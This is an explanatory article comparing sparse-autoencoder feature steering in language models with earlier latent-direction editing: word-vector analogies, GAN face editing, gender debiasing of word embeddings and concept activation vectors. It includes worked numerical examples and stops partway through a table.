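# Steering with sparse autoencoder features compared with earlier latent-direction editing

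## What is being compared?

Steering changes a neural network's output by altering the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Since 2023, one line of work has steered language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each of its units, called a feature, has a strength on a given input and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the sum when active. In the best-known case, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum strength in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

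Moving a model's internal state along a direction is an older idea than steering with sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had already done it with word vectors and image generators, and Templeton and colleagues trace their own steering experiments back to vector arithmetic in image generators. How much the sparse autoencoder adds to that idea depends on what one compares.

### Activations and latent codes

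An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or part of a word). A latent code is the list of numbers from which an image generator or an autoencoder produces its output. Both play the same role in steering, where each is a point in a space with one dimension per number and a direction is a vector in that space.

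The methods come from several kinds of model. A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary a fixed list of numbers, which training adjusts until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), trains a generator, which turns a random latent code into an image, against a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real or generated. A variational autoencoder encodes an input as a probability distribution over latent codes and rebuilds the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this with a plain autoencoder, whose encoder assigns each input a single code. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of random noise, and generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The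 transformer, the network behind current language models, keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

### The common edit

The same addition serves for all of them:

h' = h + αv

The edit is h + αv, where h is the activation or latent code, v is the direction and the number α sets how far to move. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use this formula for language models in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) had already used it, written as z + αn, to edit GAN-generated faces in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*.

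If h = (1, 2, 3), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 5, then adding αv = (3, 4, 0) to h gives h' = (4, 6, 3). A vector's component along a direction of length one is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The component along v rises from 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to 7.2, an increase of exactly α because v has length one. The component along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is at right angles to v, stays at −0.4, while the component along (0, 1, 0), which is not, rises from 2 to 6.

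That last change is a side effect. If v stands for eyeglasses in a face generator and (0, 1, 0) stands for age, adding eyeglasses also ages the face. This is called entanglement, and Shen and colleagues give eyeglasses and age as an example, since older people are more likely to wear glasses. They also found a limit on α. In a space of 512 dimensions, fewer than one in a million randomly drawn latent codes lie more than 5 units from the boundary between faces with and without some attribute. When they pushed codes well past that distance, the face stopped looking like the same person.

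### Why a direction might carry a meaning

Steering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent meaningful properties as directions. If a network instead stored "wears eyeglasses" along a curve, no fixed step would add glasses to every face. In the version of the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an input that has properties 1 and 2 with strengths x₁ and x₂ produces the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where each W is the direction for one property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates the hypothesis into two claims, that properties combine by addition and that the intensity of a property is the length of its vector. If both hold, one can add v to the existing activation and treat α as an amount.

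A strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every property as a direction, is false for at least some models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some properties as directions, has considerable support but is hard to refute, because a failure for one property in one model doesn't rule out the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims rather than a single claim. The weak version is enough for steering if it holds for the property in question at the layer being edited.

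The choice of labels also matters. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the labels instead marked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A method that needs no labels could help in such cases, where the direction exists but researchers did not first try the labels that match it.

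### More properties than dimensions

In superposition, a layer stores more properties than it has numbers by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If the directions had to be exactly at right angles, a layer with a thousand numbers could store only a thousand properties.

Three directions in a plane can't all be nearly perpendicular, but they show how properties interfere when they outnumber the dimensions. Arrows A, B and C, each of length one, point from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8, and each represents a property. Any two arrows are 120 degrees apart, so one unit of A has a component of −0.5 along both B and C.

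| Properties present | Reading along A | Reading along B | Reading along C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that discards negative values, as many do, recovers A perfectly when A is alone. If two properties are present, it recovers both at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. So the arrangement works well only if the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues tested this in small networks, using synthetic data with five properties and two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more properties, because the number of almost perpendicular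 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the idea was not theirs and has close relatives in neuroscience and in the mathematics of compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements.

Superposition is the main reason for preferring sparse dictionaries to older ways of finding directions without labels. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Research on disentangled representations, in which each coordinate controls one factor of variation, has generally assumed no more factors than dimensions. But superposition also limits how far any edit can change one property without disturbing others. On the clock face, adding two units of A lowers the readings of B and C by one each,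 whichever method found A. In a real layer the disturbance to any one property would be much smaller, and later layers may filter some of it out.

### Source, application and judgement

Two steering methods may differ in where the steering vector v comes from, how it enters the model and how researchers judge the result. If a comparison changes all three at once, readers can learn little about the effect of any one of them.

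| Source of v | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Examples with and without the property | One direction for that property |
| Variance | Unlabelled activations or latent codes | The directions of greatest variation |
| Sparsity | Unlabelled activations | The decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder |
| Training objective | A goal or penalty that applies while the model itself trains | Coordinates meant to control one factor each |

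When examples are labelled for a property, the simplest method is to average the representations of those with the property and subtract the average of those without it, which gives the difference-in-means vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method for language models that subtracts the activations of a single pair of contrasting prompts, and another that averages the differences over many pairs. A concept activation vector is instead perpendicular to a linear boundary between the two groups of activations. The two approaches can give similar directions. Herbster and colleagues took their direction from such a boundary and found that it lay close to the difference-in-means vector at every layer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) isolates the effect of the source by keeping the additive edit fixed and varying only the activations used to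 compute v.

Sparsity also differs from labels in that it yields a whole dictionary of features at once, up to 34 million in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Somebody must then choose one, which typically took Templeton and colleagues one or a few well-chosen prompts. This choice reintroduces human judgement about the target.

The effect of the same vector v depends on the rule used to apply it. Herbster and colleagues tried three rules. Suppose a token has a value of 2.2 along the honesty direction, the boundary between dishonest and honest text is 4, and typical honest text has a value of 7. The first rule, plain addition with a step of 5, moves the token to 7.2, but it also moves a token already at 8 to 13. The second moves any token below the boundary to the target of 7 and leaves the rest unchanged. The third reflects tokens below the boundary to the other side, so 2.2 becomes 5.8 and 3.9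 becomes only 4.1. Clamping, which fixes a sparse feature's strength at a chosen value, resembles the second rule in that the size of the step depends on the token's starting value.

They tested the rules on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which was instructed to deflect questions about its own failures. Another language model graded the answers for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. All three rules scored similarly, bringing honesty to roughly 62–77 with coherence at 87–89. But plain addition lowered scores on general ability tests the most, and it produced much more repetition over several turns of conversation.

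### Two senses of specificity

Specificity of detection is how reliably a concept is present in the input when a feature or direction is active. Specificity of effect is how well an edit changes the intended property without changing others. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" only for detection and test influence on behaviour as a separate claim. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) also scores concept detection and steering separately.

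The text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature does when turned up, as two features from Google's Gemma 2 models show. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes one that fires on the word "primary". Its input score, the share of its most activating words that its decoder vector also favours, is 0.82. Its output score, which measures how much turning the feature up promotes those favoured words, is 0.000005. At moderate strength the edit produced an ordinary sentence about a teacher, and at high strength the text collapsed into repetitions of "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature for "hair", which anyone choosing features by their activating text would have passed over, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

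The output score measures only half of specificity of effect, since an edit can promote the right words and still disturb the tone or the facts. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe the ideal as a vector that, when added, changes the probability of the target concept and leaves constant that of every concept that can vary independently of it. They also show how a direction that detects a concept well can fail to meet this ideal. If French text in the training data were mostly about men, a classifier for French could pick up some information about gender and still detect French well. Adding its direction might then change the gender as well as the language. Their proofs apply only to a model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, whereas steering is usually done in earlier layers. Herbster and colleagues,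 for example, got their best honesty scores around layer 26 of 80. At such depths, experiments are needed to establish whether an edit is specific.

### What would count as new

Templeton and colleagues claim that their steering differs from earlier work in two main ways. They find features without labels, and they steer Claude 3 Sonnet, which is much larger than the models in most earlier experiments. They also say they had not rigorously evaluated their features against other steering methods.

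Sparse features would make a new contribution if they did something that a difference-in-means vector, a principal component or a disentangled coordinate could not do in the same model. One example would be providing a usable direction for a property that nobody had thought to label and that earlier unlabelled methods could not isolate. Another would be changing the intended property as much as a labelled vector built from a reasonable amount of data, while changing everything else less. On this second point, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports that sparse autoencoders have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. A third would be better control, if clamping kept text coherent at strengths where simply adding the same vector made it incoherent.

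Shen and colleagues showed in 2019, using faces, that adding a vector to a model's internal state can change a meaningful property of the output, and that too large a step ruins the output. Showing either effect with sparse autoencoder features repeats those results, however striking the property. It is harder to judge whether results in larger models are new. Directions found in small networks might not have had counterparts in a commercial language model, so it was worth finding out whether they did. But that is a result about large models, and a difference-in-means vector that worked in Claude 3 Sonnet would have established it just as well.

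## What did word-vector arithmetic show?

Six years before Shen and colleagues edited faces, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) used the same kind of addition on words in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier words. The network first looks up each word in a table of learned vectors, and Mikolov and colleagues studied only this table. The network was given no labels for gender, number or tense, yet pairs of words with the same relation differed by similar vectors. For instance, the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between those for "car" and "cars".

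### Answering analogies by offset

To complete an analogy of the form "a is to b as c is to d", where d is unknown, the method scales every word vector x to length one and computes

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

This is the edit h + αv, with x_c as the starting point, x_b − x_a as the direction and α = 1. There is usually no word at exactly y, so the method searches the vocabulary for the word w whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y:

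d = the word w that maximises (x_w · y) / (‖x_w‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

Here are five made-up vectors of length one, with coordinates for royalty, maleness and ordinariness. The last column gives each word's cosine similarity to king − man + woman.

| Word | Vector | Similarity to y |
|---|---|---|
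| king | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.28 |
| man | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.36 |
| woman | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| queen | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.00 |
| throne | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.48 |

The offset woman − man is (0, −1.2, 0). Adding it to king gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is queen.

Real word vectors have no labelled coordinates, and the match is only approximate. Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?". Arithmetic on their best vectors, which had 1,600 numbers each, gave the correct answer to 39.6% of the questions. Accuracy was 62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses word counts, reached at most 16.5% after training on the same text. Random guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. The paper uses king and queen as an illustration, but the test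 did not include gender relations.

### Why the offsets line up

The pattern doesn't depend on a neural network. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, built word vectors directly from counts in Wikipedia. Each coordinate measured how strongly a word w was associated with one context c, meaning a particular word at a particular position up to two places away. The measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), with negative values set to zero:

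PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

PMI is zero if a word w and a context c occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Using a modified formula that multiplies and divides similarities, the count vectors scored 68.24% on 19,544 analogy questions from Google, and neural vectors trained on the same text scored 66.72%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that neural training preserves regularities already present in the counts. With plain addition, the count vectors scored 45.05% and the neural vectors 62.70%, so neural training seems to make the regularities easier to recover by addition.

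Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explain how counts could give rise to constant offsets. They start from an observation by the developers of GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors. Take any third word χ and compare how often it appears near "king" and near "queen". The ratio is about 1 for "food", above 1 for "he" and below 1 for "dress". For "man" and "woman" the ratios should be similar:

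p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

Arora and colleagues show that, under a simple probabilistic model of how text is produced, the product x_χ · x_w is roughly proportional to PMI(χ, w). The logarithm of the left-hand ratio equals PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen), so taking logarithms of both sides gives

x_χ · (x_king − x_queen) ≈ x_χ · (x_man − x_woman)

This holds for every word χ. If two offsets have nearly the same dot product with vectors pointing in all directions, they must be nearly the same vector.

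The argument's weak point is that the relation holds only approximately. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI, the average error was 17%, which could exceed the small gap between the best answer and the runner-up. They reply that most of the error averages out, because an offset has only a few hundred unknown numbers and each of the 68,430 words in their vocabulary gives an equation for it.

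That argument assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that real co-occurrence statistics vary much more along some directions than others. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently multiplies the chance of co-occurrence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the word vectors depend linearly on the attributes. The model also explains an earlier finding that analogies survive even if researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", because co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary are enough to determine the direction. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this kind of explanation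 to nested categories. It uses the fact that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree.

Word vectors learned from ordinary text can have a direction for a property that nobody labelled. To find that direction by subtracting one word's vector from another's, someone still has to choose a pair of words that differ in that property.

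### How much of the success was nearness?

Analogy tests normally exclude the three input words as answers. Mikolov and colleagues' printed formula omits this rule, but Levy and Goldberg include it in their statement of the method, and scores depend heavily on it. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the Google questions without the rule, the nearest word was c ("king" in the royal example) in 93% of cases and b in another 5%.

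A change to the made-up vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose that "man" and "woman" differ less in gender than "king" and "queen" do, with vectors (0, 0.28, 0.96) and (0, −0.28, 0.96). Then king − man + woman is (0.8, 0.04, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.83 to king, 0.77 to queen and 0.60 to throne. Queen ranks first only if king is excluded. The offset still helps, because throne is closer to king than queen is and would rank above queen without it.

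Linzen measured how much the offset helps by comparing it with simpler methods. One of them ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. It got 70% of the plurals right, presumably because "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the other pair is. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% of the plurals right. Over all 14 categories, the offset method scored 60%, compared with about 24% for the nearest neighbour. The offset therefore carries information, but it adds little in some categories.

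Levy and Goldberg found similar evidence when they chose d so that d − c had the same direction as b − a, without rewarding nearness to c. Accuracy on the Google questions fell from 62.70% to 14.51%. When c is "king", this search can find feminine words, but they need not be royal because nothing keeps them near "king".

The problem was clearer on harder questions. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used 98,000 questions covering 40 relations, from verb endings to animal shelters. GloVe vectors scored 26.1% with the input words excluded and 6.0% with them allowed. Accuracy also rose steeply with the cosine similarity between c and the correct answer, from 1.3% when it was below 0.1 to 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), lists both faults among the known problems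 of the method.

Researchers disagree about why the result of the addition so often stays closest to c. Rogers and colleagues suggest that the offset is typically too small to reach another word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) instead attributes the failure to the two pairs' offsets not being similar enough in direction, rather than to their small size. The difference matters for steering, where researchers can choose α. Doubling the step in the second made-up example gives (0.8, −0.52, 0), which has a similarity of 0.998 to queen. But if the offset points the wrong way, a larger α moves the vector further in the wrong direction.

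A test by Rogers and colleagues supports the second explanation. They tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs of verbs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. The others led to words such as "marries", "marrying" and "fiancée", although the starting point and the target were the same each time, so a single pair is evidently a noisy source for a direction. The vectors held more information about the relations than one offset could recover. Rogers and colleagues showed this with a method that trains a classifier on many examples of the target class, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", and then looks for a word that belongs to the class and is close to c. It scored 44.3%, and allowing the input words as answers made no real difference.

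### Removing a gender direction

Analogies test whether adding a direction adds a property. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove a property by removing its direction. In their vectors, trained on Google News, the same arithmetic leads from "king" to "queen" and from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They wanted to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" while keeping the one between "queen" and "female".

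They took the differences between ten pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and used the first principal component of those differences as the gender direction g. Each word vector w that was not gendered by definition then became

w' = w − (w · g) g

where g has length one. If g were (0, 1, 0), the vector (0.48, −0.6, 0.64) would become (0.48, 0, 0.64). Every edited word ends up with a value of zero along g, as if g were a feature clamped to zero. In a further step, they made each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

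Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the edit greatly reduced gender bias and left the vectors about as useful as before for standard tasks. They also looked for bias that doesn't involve gendered words. On a line from "football" to "softball", the five occupations closest to the softball end originally included "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the link between "receptionist" and "softball". After the edit, "infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced those three occupations.

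Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias remained after the edit. They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm, given no gender labels, split the edited vectors into two groups that matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before the edit.

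The edit removed the neutral words' component along g, as designed, but it hardly changed the distances between those words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem with a method that intervenes during training. It changes GloVe's objective to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop. The classifier still recovered the bias from the remaining coordinates with 96.53% accuracy, only slightly below the 98.65% it achieved with ordinary GloVe.

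These experiments don't show what information survived. A classifier could separate the words by learning that some concern care work and others concern sport, without any direct trace of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already warned that associations between words usually mix gender with other factors that are hard to separate. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male in the vectors, but they also have an obvious reason to be close, since both concern mathematics. The distinction hardly matters for a résumé filter, which could discriminate either way, but it does matter for the claim that a concept is a direction. If what remained was mostly subject matter, g may have captured gender fairly well, while the stereotype was spread over many other properties that go along with gender in news text.

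On either reading, a low score along g was a poor test of success, because the edit guarantees that score. A steering experiment has the same problem if it measures its effect only along the direction it changed. Gonen and Goldberg's tests were informative because they used the words' positions relative to one another, which the edit was not designed to change.

### From stored vectors to running models

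Later steering methods still add a vector, and many still find its direction by contrasting examples. A difference-in-means vector subtracts the average of one group of examples from the average of another, much as woman − man subtracts one word's vector from another's. Averaging reduces the noise that led the arithmetic from "marry" to "fiancée". Other researchers applied the arithmetic to the latent codes of image generators, or broke word vectors down into sparse sums.

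The main difference is what happens after the addition. Mikolov and colleagues looked for the real word whose vector was nearest to y, and never fed y back into the network that had produced the word vectors. That search hides errors, since any y close enough to "queen" returns exactly "queen", and even a very poor y returns some ordinary word. When researchers edit the middle of a language model, no such search corrects the result. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, took their features from a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so the second half of the network has to process whatever vector the edit produces, and the output can be incoherent text.

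A debiased table of word vectors can serve as the input to another system, such as a résumé filter, but each edit to a word's vector applies to every text in which the word appears. "Bank" has a single entry whether the sentence is about rivers or money. In a transformer, the activation at "bank" also depends on the words before it, so a steering vector that works in one sentence has to work on a different activation in the next.

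## How were directions built from labelled examples?

After doing arithmetic on word vectors, one has to search for a real word near the result. An image generator needs no such search, because it can turn any latent code into a picture. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) applied the same arithmetic to faces in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a GAN on about 350,000 unlabelled face images from the web, chose generated faces that showed some property, and did arithmetic on the latent codes that had produced them. To give a woman glasses, they took the code of a man with glasses, subtracted that of a man without glasses and added that of a woman without glasses.

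Single codes gave unstable results, but averaging three codes for each kind of face made the arithmetic work consistently. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced noisy overlaps because the faces did not line up. Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. When they added fractions of it to new random codes, the faces turned. This was already steering with a difference-in-means vector, computed from a handful of examples. Their evidence was a set of pictures, and they did not measure what else changed.

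### Editing photographs through a classifier

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* that the edit doesn't need a generator. They used VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. To add a beard, they averaged its activations over photographs of men with beards, subtracted the average over men without, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations of the photograph they wanted to change. They then adjusted an image's pixels step by step to match its activations to the result, penalising noise.

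Ideally the vector would be the difference between one photograph of a man with a beard and the same photograph without it. Comparing a group of bearded men with a group of different men without beards only approximates this, because the vector also includes any other average difference between the groups. If the bearded men are older on average, adding the vector also ages the face. Upchurch and colleagues therefore used only the 100 photographs in each group most similar to the one being edited, for example in age and hair colour, so they computed a new vector for every photograph they edited.

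In a blind test, 136 people compared the edits with those of a generative autoencoder that other researchers had trained for the task. They chose the image that best showed the new attribute while keeping the person's identity. They preferred the simpler method by 12 to 1 across six attributes and 38 photographs of men. The ratio ranged from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. The autoencoder also edited faces by adding vectors, so the advantage presumably came from the activations and the choice of examples.

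### Boundaries in a generator's latent space

Shen and colleagues replaced the handful of chosen faces with a large set that a classifier labelled automatically. Their method, InterFaceGAN, has four steps:

1. Draw 500,000 random latent codes and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a separate network trained on labelled photographs of celebrities.
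3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. Fit a linear support vector machine to the codes of 70% of them. This is a classifier that places a flat boundary between two groups with the widest possible margin.
4. Take the vector n of length one perpendicular to the boundary, and generate a new face from z + αn.

The boundaries were 95.6–100% accurate on the faces held back from step 3. They were 75.3–90.3% accurate on the other 480,000, partly because many of those faces are ambiguous, such as middle-aged ones. The labels had only two values, but moving along n changed the faces gradually. The method also worked for image quality, which is not a facial attribute. After labelling 4,000 badly generated images by hand, the researchers found a "quality" direction and used it to repair some of the generator's mistakes.

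Several directions overlapped. In Progressive GAN, the first of two generators tested, the cosine similarity was 0.49 between age and gender, 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses, and 0.38 between age and eyeglasses. These values are close to the correlations between the attributes in the generated faces, which resemble those in the training photographs. Pose and smile were each almost perpendicular to all the other directions.

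With a similarity of 0.49, one step along the age direction also moves the code 0.49 steps along the gender direction. To age a face without changing its gender, Shen and colleagues removed the overlap with the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had applied to word vectors:

n_age − (n_age · n_gender) n_gender

The new vector has no component along gender. Its component along the original age direction is 1 − 0.49² = 0.76, so the edit loses about a quarter of its effect on age unless the step is longer. In the example pictures, faces that had turned male as they aged now kept their gender. The same subtraction can hold several attributes fixed at once.

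To measure unwanted changes, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) edited 2,000 generated faces with the original directions, before any subtraction, and scored them again. The table gives the average change in each score after edits along the age direction. StyleGAN, the second generator, first converts the random code into another code in a space called W, and this second code controls the picture.

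| Generator | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| StyleGAN, edited in W | +0.54 | +0.03 | +0.20 |

In Progressive GAN, ageing a face changed its gender score by more than two-thirds as much as its age score. In StyleGAN, ageing a face barely changed its gender score but still added glasses.

Subtraction can't remove the glasses, because the age and eyeglasses directions in W are almost perpendicular, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN learned an age direction that includes glasses, separate from the direction that changes glasses alone. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee that an edit changes only one attribute, because the result also depends on what the generator does with the edited code. In Progressive GAN, ageing a face barely changed the eyeglasses score, but adding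 glasses raised the age score considerably. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference, because the similarity of age to eyeglasses is the same as that of eyeglasses to age.

Shen and colleagues also used a face recognition network to measure how much each edit changed the person's apparent identity. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, changing gender in Progressive GAN scored 0.61 and adding a smile scored 0.24. In W the scores were 0.40 and 0.21. Some loss of identity may be unavoidable when an edit changes gender, so a single threshold for acceptable side effects would not suit every attribute.

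The method can only find directions for attributes that have a classifier. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose looking for directions without labels.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used almost the same construction, but to find out whether a concept such as "striped" matters when an image classifier recognises a zebra, even if nobody trained the classifier on stripes.

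To build a direction for "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures of a concept were enough. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

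The next step measures the network's sensitivity to the concept. Let h be the network's score for "zebra", as a function of the activation a at the chosen layer. For a picture x with activation a(x), the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. Its dot product with v is the directional derivative S, the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves along v. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so making the activation slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score.

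The method is called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity S is positive. The score depends only on the sign of S, so sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.0004 contribute equally.

A classifier trained on two random sets of pictures also yields a vector, which may score high by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the concept vector, typically 500 times, each time against a new random set. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value that indicates no consistent influence. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, this test removed a spurious result that "dotted" was important for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

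They also tested the method on a task where they could estimate the right answer. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on captions of differing reliability. They then measured how much each network relied on the captions by removing them. TCAV scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a decision, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

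TCAV uses a derivative to measure how the output would begin to change if the activation moved along a direction, but it does not move the activation. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found that the network gave weight to aneurysms when predicting the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe one. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight there, but TCAV provided no way to make that change. The derivative at the starting point also does not establish what a large step would do, as the faces that lost their identity illustrate.

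### Editing with concept activation vectors

Other researchers later used these vectors for editing. In *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*, Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on 3D shapes and moved its latent codes along concept vectors to give a reference design more or less of a chosen characteristic. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) mention similar edits in diffusion autoencoders, such as using a concept vector to make a face smile.

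*Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) applies the edit to text. For each prompt, it calculates the smallest step that brings the concept classifier's probability to a target, instead of using one strength for all prompts. Suppose the classifier gives a prompt's activation an 88% probability of toxicity, which corresponds to a value of 2 along a vector of length one. A target of 10% corresponds to −2.2, so the step is −4.2. An activation already at −3 needs no edit. This avoids changing acceptable text, but it relies on the classifier's probability predicting the output well. The edit lowers that probability by construction, just as removing the gender direction from word vectors removed their component along it.

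Concept vectors can also be entangled with one another. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts them by penalising pairs that are not at right angles. It uses the adjusted vectors to insert concepts one at a time in generative models and to suppress features that classifiers wrongly rely on. The StyleGAN results suggest that right angles alone may not be enough to disentangle concepts.

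A concept vector also varies with the random examples used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Halving the typical deviation therefore takes about four times as many examples. Vectors for the same concept can also differ between layers, and adding examples doesn't fix this. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes an image classifier in which the vector for "cross" from one layer indicated a positive influence on a prediction, while the vector from the next layer indicated a negative one. The paper speculates that vectors from different layers represent different components of the same concept. Someone who edits with such a vector should therefore test it at the layer where it will be added.

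### Why a better detector can steer worse

Difference-in-means vectors and classifier normals can be nearly the same, as they were in Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiments. They can also differ substantially, as a made-up layer with two numbers shows. Suppose that wearing glasses adds (2, 0) to the activation, and that a picture's brightness t adds t times (1, 1). Here are eight pictures:

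| Brightness | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−3, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |

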